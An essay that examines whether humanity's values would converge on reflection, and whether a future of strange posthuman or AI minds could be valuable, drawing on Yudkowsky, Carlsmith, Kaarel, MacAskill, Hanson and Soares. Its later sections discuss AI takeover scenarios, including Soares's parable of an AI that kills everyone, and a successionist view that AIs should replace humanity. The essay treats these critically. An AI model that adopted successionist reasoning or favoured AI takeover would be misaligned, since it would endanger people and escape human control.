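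A toy model with invented numbers shows how a society's members could come to agree on values that depend on chance. Suppose that values lie on a line and two members of a society start 10 units apart. In each generation, conversation halves the gap between them, and random events push both of them one unit in the same direction, either left or right. After 100 generations the two agree almost perfectly. But if the same society's history ran twice with different random events, the two versions would typically end up about √(2 × 100) ≈ 14 units apart, which is further than the two members were at the start. Agreement within a civilisation is therefore weak evidence that it has discovered anything about which values are right.

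Yudkowsky expected some disagreement to remain. He uses "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what a person would come to want. One of his examples, which is close to Kaarel's child, is someone whose whole future depends on who they decide to be when they grow up. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't yet made, he thinks the AI should leave the options open and wait.

Where people's wishes conflict, he wanted the AI to consider how strong and clear each preference is, as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant descendants would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a decent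 reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the same document he reconsidered these rules and decided that they might belong in a system people chose afterwards, not in the starting design.

He thinks that if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI shouldn't guess, and the attempt should "fail visibly and safely". He accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and that setting up the process differently could lead to different end points, each approved of by the people living there. This doesn't trouble him as long as each would be a nice place to live. That is sensible if the end points are about equally good, as the four careers may be.

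### Which way of growing up?

*On the limits of idealized values* examines the idea behind such plans, that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept this. Like Velleman, he worries that different ways of idealising a person may give different results.

A robot built to make paperclips could become much cleverer and keep the same goal, if that goal were written in one part of its program. People's values are bound up with their beliefs, habits and feelings, so nobody can improve a person's thinking without also affecting their values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains nothing false but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether her idealised self would read it. Before reading it, she would call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. Even if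 her idealised self eventually reads every book, she may end up with different values if she reads this one first.

Carlsmith also imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, and can only explain that the patterns are a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies. He would agree about the lights if he went through the process that produced this being, but that doesn't settle whether he should trust the process.

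It is hard to see what could single out the right procedure for reflecting on values. Someone could know all the facts and still not know how to settle a conflict between two things they want for their own sake. People could rely on their present opinions about how to reflect, but they may be torn about that too, and they couldn't discover that they had chosen a bad method. They also can't work out which method their idealised self would choose without already having a method of idealising. If the people a method produces approve of it, that is only weak evidence for the method, since brainwashing could also produce people who approved of brainwashing.

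A civilisation would have to settle all this and also decide how to combine its members' conclusions. Carlsmith mentions a group that can't agree on a voting procedure. Telling the group to vote on the matter using the best procedure doesn't help, because its members disagree about which procedure is best.

Without a privileged procedure, people can still make mistakes about how to get what they want, and their possible idealised selves may agree on some things. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly sure that a life spent eating bricks would be a mistake. On other questions, he treats these selves as advisers. He pictures a civilisation of ghostly copies of himself who explore new ideas for as long as they like. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to them. As they become stranger he trusts them less, and eventually whether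 they have gone wrong becomes more a matter for him to decide than to find out.

In comments on LessWrong, Kaarel takes the related view that people's values come from thinking, including thinking with other people, and that no secret values are waiting for them before they start. Kaarel also thinks it is fine for family and friends to influence those values. On this view, growing up together would be how humanity comes to want things. If humanity grew up a second time, it could come to want different things without having misread what it already wanted either time.

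### Why civilisations might agree

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out arguments for and against the view that most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and would also want to bring it about.

One reason to hope for convergence is that many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could correct such factual errors, along with errors of reasoning that people recognise once someone points them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the values that almost everyone already shares, such as health, wealth and autonomy. Yudkowsky adds that goodwill combines more easily than hatred. Two groups who hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, whereas people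 like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who cared about everybody, wanted compatible things.

If moral truths exist and careful thinkers tend to find them, that would be the strongest reason to expect values to converge. Two civilisations that had never met would both discover that 2+2 is 4, and they might discover what is valuable in a similar way. Or perhaps having a good experience inclines any creature to believe that the experience is good, which could lead very different minds to the same conclusion.

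Reflection might never finish. In *An Advent of Thought*, a collection of notes on thinking and values, Kaarel (2025) finds it very strange to picture history as a long period of reflection that comes to an end. The note *thinking (ever better) will continue* argues this partly on the grounds that how to think is an infinite problem and that mathematics doesn't seem to be running out of interesting problems. If reflection never ends, we can't settle disputes about value by asking what people would believe once they had finished thinking.

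But people can agree on some answers in a subject that has no end. Mathematicians in two isolated civilisations would never finish their work and might study very different things, yet both would probably prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Whether the civilisations' values would converge depends on whether questions about value also have answers that both would reach, and Kaarel's argument that thinking has no end leaves this open.

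### Why they might not

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that today's agreement will last. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on wanting them while disagreeing about what they are for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want hospitals. With vastly better technology, the first might try to create lives of unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second would see little value in those lives.

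People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions. After 10 metres the walkers must be close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. This comparison assumes that reflection doesn't lead people towards the same values. If all the walkers were looking for the same town, a longer walk would bring them closer together.

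Moral progress may be weaker evidence that a civilisation's values would converge than it seems. Over the past few centuries, attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have improved in much of the world, and different societies have grown more alike. But people today got their standards from the same history that they are judging, so it would be surprising if they didn't prefer modern values. Any civilisation that approves of how its values have changed is likewise judging the change by standards that the change helped produce.

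MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest other explanations for the trend. Liberal values may have spread partly because liberal countries happened to win wars, or because such values suit industrial economies, an advantage that may not last once AI does most of the work. Pressure to conform also contributes. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president reported a divine revelation against new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Abolishing slavery could still have been an improvement if these explanations are right, and what enslaved people said about slavery is much better evidence that it was than the later shift in opinion. But people who suffer a wrong have often had to fight to end it, which the roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day can't do.

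MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if there are no moral truths to discover, people's values have too many "free parameters" (settings that neither facts nor logic fix) to converge. Even two utilitarians who wanted as much happiness as possible would need to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of experience contain the most of it, and what sort of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. There may be a vast range of possible experiences that no human has ever had, and shared human preferences won't make everyone pick the same one.

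If there is a moral truth, it would help people's moral beliefs converge, but perhaps not their motivations. Many people already think they ought to give more to charity but don't, and others would rather not hear the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask you to imagine buying your partner a birthday present. After countless years of reflection, you might conclude that your partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, and that you should spend the money differently. Most people who learned they would reach this conclusion would probably still buy the present.

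The two authors therefore doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another while aliens and AIs would not. If something were strong enough to bring all humans to exactly the same values, it would probably affect other minds as well. This reasoning holds only if exact agreement is necessary. Shared human preferences might be enough to produce rough agreement, and whether that would suffice depends on how precise a good future has to be.

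### How small is the target?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the convergence has to be very precise. They start from a claim in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value the future could hold, unless people make serious and coordinated efforts to find the best ones. They compare reaching such a future to sailing to a small, distant island.

A civilisation has to answer many separate moral questions, and a bad answer to any of them might greatly reduce the value of its future. It could mistreat digital minds (minds that run on computers), or create far too few people or far too many. Suppose there are ten such questions and each wrong answer halves the value of the future. A civilisation that got three wrong would achieve only an eighth of the value it could have. Better technology makes this problem worse, because it lets people pursue one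 theory of value so thoroughly that they leave hardly anything that is valuable according to other theories.

MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through the arguments about convergence and compromise, he raised this to between 5 and 10 per cent. Both figures are personal judgments, but they show how much he thinks is at stake.

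If he is even roughly right, a civilisation could miss most of what was possible. The four careers differed much less. In the earlier invented ratings, the adults scored their own lives between 80 and 95, so even the lowest-scoring career would give the child 84 per cent of the best score. An engineer who called composing "much worse" seemed to be exaggerating, but someone from one future who said the same about another might be right. A bad verdict from another path is still weak evidence, but ignoring a true one could do far more harm when the choice is between futures than when it is between careers.

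The target is narrow only on some views of what matters. It is much easier to hit if a large, free and happy society, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a common-sense utopia, is about as good as things get. The narrow-target claim also assumes that we can place very different futures on one scale. If a civilisation devoted to music and one devoted to mathematics were on a par, neither would fall short for not being the other, and they would be mistaken if each thought that the other had missed almost everything of value.

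### Following several paths at once

A society can have mathematicians, philosophers, engineers and composers at once, so it doesn't need to decide which of them has the best life, whereas a child who becomes a composer largely has to give up the other three careers. How much this helps the society depends on what each group wants.

Suppose each of four groups wants the whole future to be devoted to its own pursuit. They could share the resources equally, or they could follow only one path, as the child does, and choose it by a fair lottery. Let r be the share of resources that a group controls, and let v(r) be the fraction of its greatest possible value that the group achieves.

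| How the group values resources | v(r) | An equal share (r = 1/4) | A 1 in 4 chance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs only 1 per cent of them | 1 if r is at least 0.01 | 1 | 0.25 |
| By their square root | √r | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Linearly, in proportion to the amount | r | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| By their square | r² | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

A group that values resources by their square root gets twice as much value from sharing as it would from the lottery on average, and easily satisfied groups get everything they want. A group that values resources linearly gets a guaranteed quarter of them instead of a one in four chance of everything, which is safer but no better on average. A group that values resources by their square would prefer the lottery.

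Most people's personal wants level off, since nobody can live in a thousand houses. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once people are enormously rich, they will spend most of their resources on whichever wants level off most slowly. Those wants may be altruistic, but someone could also want an endless series of galaxies to own or shrines to themselves. Present giving isn't very encouraging. The world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

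### How trade could help

Groups that want different things can do better by trading than by keeping an equal split. Suppose one group wants a pleasant human society in the Milky Way and cares about nothing beyond it, while another wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where. Each starts with half of the Milky Way and half of every other galaxy within reach, and the value each gets is proportional to its share of the resources it cares about. For simplicity, assume the Milky Way contains 1 per cent of all the resources, though the true figure would be far smaller. Before trading, each group gets 50 per cent of its maximum value. If the first group swaps its half of the other galaxies for the second's half of the Milky Way, the first gets 100 per cent and the second gets 99 per cent.

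MacAskill and Moorhouse, who use a similar example, think such deals are the most likely way to reach one of the best futures if the target is narrow. Only some people would have to find the right values and care about acting on them, and they could trade with everyone else. Groups might also differ over how soon they want things or how much risk they will accept. Superintelligent AI could find and negotiate a huge number of deals, and make contracts that nobody could break.

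Two groups can also use the same resources for both their purposes. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. This could help even the four linear groups in the table. If a society gave each group 60 per cent of what it would get from having everything its own way, they would all get 0.6 instead of 0.25. A civilisation that wrote many fugues might come close to this for the composers and the mathematicians, though perhaps not for the engineers.

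### When trade fails

Linear groups are the hardest to satisfy, because each may want all matter used in one particular way. A compromise that is half bliss and half something else may be worth little to either side. Groups that seem similar can have less to offer each other than groups that seem different. Annie and Bob, for example, both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, and no act of worship would satisfy both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

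Groups also need something to trade with. If a few people controlled everything, the best values might not be represented among them. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand had altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about one in a hundred of the people with linear wants. Altruists would then start with a small share of resources, and other linear groups would have little reason to sell them more. Majority rule could also prevent trade, since a majority might ban something it didn't care for even if a minority valued it above everything else.

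Threats are worse, because they can make bargaining harmful. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over his resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or she carries out the threat. A few such threats could spoil an otherwise excellent future. Suppose that 2 per cent of resources went into carrying out threats and the rest were used well, and that each unit used on threats did 50 times as much harm as a unit used well did good. The total value would be 0.98 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02, slightly worse than nothing.

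MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if people could prevent such threats, trade would probably fail to produce one of the best futures only if the correct view of value were linear. They are very unsure which view is correct. They recommend using at least enough resources to satisfy the easily satisfied views, because this would take only a tiny share of what the cosmos contains.

### Many judges and no outsiders

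The four adults in Kaarel's example never meet, since at most one will exist. But in a society, mathematicians and composers can read each other's work, marry each other and change jobs. An engineer who calls music a waste of time may have to defend that view to a sister who plays the cello. People who live with such disagreements get more chances to find out where they are wrong than the child's possible adult selves do.

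Having many judges helps less if they all learned their values from one another. A million people who absorbed the same opinions at school don't provide a million independent pieces of evidence, even if they hold those opinions sincerely. In the toy model, conversation made the members of each society agree with one another but didn't bring the two societies closer together.

The child exists on all four paths, but a civilisation's different futures would also have different people judging them. If a civilisation turned to music this century instead of mathematics, then after enough generations it would contain none of the people who would otherwise have lived, and its population might be much larger or smaller. Each population might be happy with its own world. Bykvist's diagonal rule only compares lives open to the same person, so we can't use it to decide which population it would be better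 to have.

A child raised in an odd household can visit other families and notice that they live differently. Countries have also been corrected from outside, as when Britain pressed other countries to abolish the slave trade. Humanity as a whole knows of no other civilisation that could correct it. If its values went badly wrong everywhere at once, nobody outside would object, and later generations would probably approve of the values they grew up with. Communities could act as outsiders for one another, but they would first have to develop separately for a few centuries.

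## Telling a valuable strange future from a worthless one

Kaarel's note answers a question that somebody raised in a discussion about what kind of future to aim for. Videos of a world that humanity had spent a million years growing into might look as meaningless to us as videos of one run by alien AIs, so why prefer the human world? ("Alien" here describes what the AIs would be like, since people on Earth would presumably have built them.)

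The question is only about the worlds that come after AIs replace people. It leaves out the near term, including what happens to the people who are replaced, which is probably most people's main objection.

### Kaarel's replies

In *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, Kaarel first doubts that the two worlds would look equally strange. A living species usually has more in common with its ancestors than with the other species that lived alongside them. A dolphin looks like a shark, but it breathes air and feeds its young milk, as its land-dwelling ancestors did some 50 million years ago. Similarly, in the human future, our descendants might still do research, invent things, teach and make friends. Kaarel admits that these projects would have become very odd and that we wouldn't like every part of them at first sight.

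Kaarel also cares about who guides the future. Human laws, culture and judgement would have guided the human future, including how they themselves changed. Kaarel thinks people value this partly for its own sake, as someone might rather run their own life badly than have a stranger run it well. But the main reason is that Kaarel expects human standards to get more things right than the alternatives would.

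As a world develops, outsiders find it harder to tell whether it is going well. A monk from 1300 who watched a video of an operation would see a masked man cutting open a sleeping woman. He would have to learn about anaesthetics and infection before he could judge it well. This is why Kaarel wants the observer to follow the decisions that led to the future world, in order, before judging it.

An observer might do all this alone and still dislike the result. Kaarel then imagines another version of that observer, who has lived in that world all along, helped to shape it and thinks it is wonderful. Kaarel, who rejects relativism, doesn't ask the observer to defer to this insider. Kaarel concludes that people today should expect a human future, if things go right, to contain a great deal that we can't yet understand but would come, correctly, to value. Kaarel expects an alien future to be just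 as hard to understand but worth nothing.

The condition "if things go right" makes the comparison a little unfair, because a human future that goes right will beat an average AI future almost by definition. To compare the two kinds of future, we would need to know how often each goes right.

### The AIs would approve too

The AIs might have long-running projects and standards that had guided their history, and they might think their world was wonderful. So the inhabitants' approval of a human future can't show that it is better, just as finding one more composer who is glad to be one tells us little about the value of composing. Suppose someone thinks that 40 per cent of human futures would be good but only 1 per cent of AI futures (the numbers are invented). If nearly every civilisation ends up approving of itself, learning that the inhabitants of both futures approve should hardly change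 either figure, so this person needs some other reason for the difference.

The analogy with the child makes this harder for Kaarel. It weakens any negative judgment an outsider might make of the human future, but people today are also outsiders to the AI future. If a mathematician should discount her contempt for the composer's life, perhaps we should discount our contempt for the AIs' world.

We could reply that we don't have to be neutral, because we are the ones choosing and the human future is ours. Adams's wish for humanity to survive, even if a more excellent species could replace it, was partial in this way. Partiality may justify preferring the human future, but it doesn't support Kaarel's further claim that the AIs' world would be worthless.

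### Keeping what people value now

Continuity with present values is probably the easiest difference to observe, but it may not last. If each generation kept 99 per cent of the previous one's values and replaced the rest, less than 1 per cent of today's values would remain after 500 generations of 25 years, or 12,500 years. For half of them to last a million years, or 40,000 generations, each generation would have to keep about 99.998 per cent. Even slow drift would therefore leave little of what we now care about, though values don't really come in percentages and some may last much better than others.

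Continuity can also preserve bad things. A future that spread today's factory farms over thousands of planets would have more in common with the present than one that closed them. A future that filled the world with happy humans of the present kind would keep much of what people value now, yet Kaarel thinks it would be much worse than a future with a wild variety of galaxy-beings.

A break with present values can also be an improvement. A Roman slave-owner would have seen the end of slavery as the loss of nearly everything his household depended on.

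### Steps that seemed acceptable at the time

Perhaps what matters is how the values changed. Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, judges whether a change of values is legitimate by how it came about, whatever the new values are. Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, and listens for weeks until he hears it, much like Callard's music student. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches whatever a video site recommends and becomes obsessed with jazz within a few weeks.

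Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between. She suggests the difference is how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She offers this as a starting point, not a full account.

She applies the idea to AI in a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, and in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values develop, so she wants alignment to ensure that they do this without changing values illegitimately or preventing legitimate changes. The second requirement is easier to forget. An AI would violate it by holding humanity to its present opinions forever.

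A series of legitimate steps can still end badly. A town might offer lonely pensioners a program to talk to. They enjoy it, so parents try it with their children, who find it more patient than other children are. Each generation votes to improve the programs and spends a little less time with other people. After a century nobody has any friends or wants any. The programs have never deceived anyone, and people can switch them off whenever they like, but nobody wants to. Every step seems to pass Ammann's test, yet most people today would think the town had lost something important.

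A stricter test is whether the first pensioners would have agreed to the final result. They would probably have refused. But most people in 1700 would probably have refused to let women vote, so this test would block improvements as well as corruption.

An illegitimate step can also do good. Ammann considers a button that would magically make everyone peaceful. Her test rules out pressing it unless the button somehow respects everyone's own judgement. She accepts that she will sometimes pass up good changes, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse ones.

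Kaarel's two futures differ in legitimacy at the start, since AIs that promptly replaced humanity would presumably do so without its consent. That would make the takeover wrong, but we could infer little from that about the value of what came afterwards. A country founded by conquest can have excellent universities a thousand years later. And if people freely handed the world over to AIs, even the handover might be legitimate.

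### Taking part

Unlike the solitary observer, Kaarel's insider has lived in the human future throughout. Taking part can teach people what they can't learn from reports, as the composer's twenty years taught her to hear more in music. But the AIs would take part in their world too, and so do the guards at a prison camp. The guards know more about the camp than any visitor, but their approval doesn't make the visitor's horror a mistake.

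Whether we take part in a future makes a clearer difference to who benefits from it. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, separates whether it would be good to be posthuman from whether it would be good for us to become posthuman. A posthuman, in his sense, far exceeds any present human in healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards. Turning into Haydn still might not be good for Bloggs, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality, and so might cease to exist.

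Becoming posthuman needn't be like that. Bostrom imagines someone who becomes healthier and clearer-headed, and swaps television for a saxophone in a jazz band. At 170 this person enjoys music and games that no present human could follow. Bostrom thinks the case for calling this the same person is strongest under certain conditions:

- The change adds to the person's capacities without taking any away, and they can still use the old ones from time to time.
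- It happens gradually, and they freely and competently choose each step.
- They keep their memories, many of their basic desires and many of their relationships.
- The change fits the story of their life as they understand it.

He doesn't insist on all of these. People also emigrate, change careers and convert to new religions, and he sees no reason to set a stricter standard for changes that involve technology.

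Bostrom's main comparison is with growing up. Adults think in ways that no infant could, and don't remember what being a small child was like. If such large changes meant that one person had ended and another had begun, it would seem bad for children to grow up, but nobody thinks it is. Bostrom adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would think it a misfortune not to. This is less convincing, because many people develop dementia in old age and we don't pity those who escape it. Growing up is good for children because of what it lets them do and enjoy, so a posthuman life would have to be good for similar reasons.

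Bostrom's argument still gives Kaarel an asymmetry between the human and AI futures that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. If people alive today grew into galaxy-beings, the human future could be good for them, whereas the AIs' world could be splendid without benefiting the people it had replaced. But this applies only to people who live long enough to take part, and a few of them might have reason to decline. Bostrom gives the example of Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, including her wish that he stay human. The argument also concerns what is good for particular people, so it doesn't show that one world is better overall.

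### Getting it right

Kaarel relies most on correctness, claiming that people in the human future would *correctly* come to see their projects as profound. If they did, that future would be valuable whatever anyone today thought of the videos. But an onlooker can't use correctness as a test, because checking whether the inhabitants were right about value requires already knowing what is valuable.

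Correctness might not favour humans either. If there are truths about value and careful thinkers tend to find them, AIs might find them first, but they might not care about them. A con man may understand exactly what would be good for the widow he is cheating. Similarly, an AI civilisation could hold every correct belief about value and still fill its galaxies with something worthless.

We might at least trust minds that know more than we do. Carlsmith imagines about ten million minds, each running on a 50-floor building full of computers, that spend a thousand years trying to understand everything. We could defer to them on questions we already ask, such as which drugs would treat a cancer or how to compare populations of different sizes. He calls this *concrete deference*. *Sublime deference* is trust in minds that are thinking about things we can't conceive of. People in 1500 might have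 expected us to know the best way to perform an exorcism by now. We can describe how we understand what troubled the people they thought were possessed, but we no longer think in terms of possession. Our descendants may drop some of our questions about consciousness and value in the same way.

We could test concrete deference up to a point. If the minds' drugs keep curing people, we have good reason to believe them about the next drug. But a con man could also supply drugs that work, so their success wouldn't show what they wanted. With sublime deference, we wouldn't understand their answers well enough to test them. Carlsmith also stipulates that his minds began as scans of human brains and set out to find the truth, which someone watching videos of an unknown future couldn't assume.

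### AIs as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people are wrong to draw the line between humans and AIs. His 2023 blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* argues that our descendants were never going to share our values. Human cultures vary enormously, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. Hanson expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, culture would change as much in a decade as it now does in five centuries. Our descendants would soon have values that seemed alien to us even if nobody built another AI.

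In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson goes further and says that AIs are literally our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of you shape how you and your descendants behave, and he thinks that most of these have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies towards laughter, friendship, art and inquiry, and he expects AIs to pass these on to the AIs they build. He compares fear of AI to banning people from leaving Earth in case those in space one day dominate. Since the people in space would also be our descendants, he thinks it makes no sense to take Earth's side against them before any of them exist.

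Hanson adds that natural selection generally favours creatures that favour their descendants, including very different ones, but this is a poor reason to welcome AIs. Bostrom points out that donating sperm to fertility clinics might be the best way for a man to spread his genes widely, and says he knows of no moral philosopher who thinks this is the human good. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview on The Trajectory podcast, Hanson warns that humanity is losing its capacity to adapt. A civilisation that can't adapt probably won't last, but weeds adapt very well and a galaxy full of them would be a disappointing successor, so adaptability isn't enough to make a future valuable.

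The argument from drift is stronger. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, used it against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Hanson paraphrases them, they argue that you can't predict what a mind will want in new circumstances from the process that formed it. For example, it would have been very hard to foresee that humans would like ice cream or that peacocks would like giant tails. They conclude that AIs will want strange things and kill us to get them, and probably won't even be happy. Hanson objects that this reasoning would condemn any descendants, human or not, that learning or selection had changed. He suspects that joy is common among possible minds, that training helps predict what a mind will want, and that people may have a long time to respond to how AIs behave.

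In January 2026, Hanson's post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers argued about the ice cream. Falk Lieder thought a liking for it was predictable, because animals evolve rough detectors for things they need, and something new that closely resembles those things will set the detectors off. Developers might foresee similar misfires in AI. Erich Grunewald doubted that this reasoning could have predicted peacocks' tails, or poetry, chess and monasticism. If he is right, nobody could have predicted much of what makes human life interesting, so our inability to predict what a mind will want doesn't show that its wants will be worthless, though it also gives us no reason to expect them to be good.

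A reader commenting on the original version of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* compared minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, but that doesn't mean every change to an engine's design will break it. A skilled engineer may improve the design, but random changes will surely ruin it. This seems to be the best reply to Hanson, because it explains how someone could welcome some changes in values and fear others. It also makes the human future look less safe, since nobody planned most of the past changes in human values. Carlsmith argues that if drift in values would make the human future worthless by our standards, people who care about the future should want more control over it.

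*Value Deathism*, an older LessWrong post, quotes Hanson as saying it is "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to differ from ours. The post compares this attitude to making peace with death, which people more readily call acceptable because they can't see how to avoid it. If the future is devoted to something worthless, the loss is the same whether values changed suddenly or over thousands of years.

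Readers replied that some changes aren't losses. One asked whether people are any worse off for having come to value sex at puberty. This example has the usual problem that puberty also produced the adult who approves of it. Another reader thinks their ancestors, who disapproved of lending money at interest, would have changed their minds if they had seen how well modern loans work. That is a better example because the ancestors could have come to agree by learning facts, without first acquiring their descendants' values.

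### Strange minds and empty worlds

Soares agrees with Hanson that a good future could be full of strange minds. He would count it as a win if they had fun in ways he could hardly understand, and he doesn't want to lock in present human values. He likes vanilla ice cream, but he wants other people to have whatever flavor they enjoy, and aliens to have whatever satisfies them.

Soares denies that every intelligent mind will share this generous wish. In one of his parables, human explorers meet the drones of an ant queen and assume that she cares about other creatures that can feel, but she would like to kill them all and lay her eggs in their corpses. The humans can wish her well even if she doesn't return the wish. Soares thinks AIs will care about other minds only if people work out how to make them care.

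So someone can value strange minds without valuing everything a strange mind makes. In another parable, an AI kills everyone and fills many galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complicated and the puppets never repeat a remark, but the AI has no feelings and nobody is left to watch.

If an AI future turned out like that, the symmetry objection would fail, because nobody in it would approve of anything. A program might still print "this world is wonderful", but nobody would be enjoying the world or suffering in it. On most theories of well-being, nothing there would be good for anyone. Whether AIs would have experiences is a separate question, and Soares is much more pessimistic about it than Hanson. Even if they did, the future might not be good, because the AIs could be miserable or enjoy cruelty.

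### Handing over on purpose

Some people want AIs to take over, a view critics call successionism. Successionists believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, and conclude that aligning them with human values would be wrong. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox report from May 2026, describes one of their gatherings. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they didn't necessarily agree with the hosts. If AIs were morally better than us, we should take their judgement seriously. But we would still have to work out whether they were, and their own belief that they were better wouldn't be enough to show it.

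Successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Jan Kulveit's 2025 post *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so people may be drawn to ideas that present humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable. Elster's fox belittled the grapes he couldn't reach, while a successionist might praise a fate that seems unavoidable. This is a reason to examine successionists' arguments more carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

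*Alignment and succession* argues against successionism and distinguishes two versions of it. In one, humans would still exist but AIs would make the decisions, and in the other, only AIs would be left to have good or bad experiences. The essay compares successionists to someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and smell nicer. Nobody can list everything that is good about a forest, so a substitute built from such a list would probably leave something out.

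One reader thought plastic plants were too easy an example to criticise. Logging and disease have already changed America's forests so much that few people have ever seen a full-grown chestnut. Technology might bring the great trees back, or create a forest where the trees bear peaches and have natural handholds for climbing. People today could recognise that as an improvement because it builds on what they already like about forests, but we might not be able to tell whether a future with Kaarel's galaxy-beings would be an improvement.

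Another reader felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, because neither was likely to be closer than the other to the reader's values. Kaarel's argument depends on denying this. People who expect to live that long themselves, as in Bostrom's version, would find it easier to deny.

The essay advises people to defend their own share of the universe without having to prove they deserve it. The reader who liked the improved forest answered that AI companies, and eventually AIs, could say the same. The reader also imagined people fifty years from now who know an AI so wise and kind that they would rather leave the world to it than to children of their own, and asked why someone who expects to believe this correctly in fifty years shouldn't believe it now.

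If you knew that your future belief would be right, you should agree with it now. But you know at most that you might come to believe it, and fifty years with a charming AI could persuade you of it whether or not it was true. Harman's fourteen-year-old could be just as sure that she would love her baby. So there is good reason to wait. A contributor to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* thinks it worth spending more than the next ten years out of a billion on understanding value drift before allowing much of it, but grants that people might put off change forever. Kaarel wants humans to keep becoming more capable themselves and, for a long time at least, to build no AIs more capable than individual humans, except smarter versions of individual people. Later generations could still create successors if they wanted them, whereas a generation that had handed over the world probably couldn't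 get it back.
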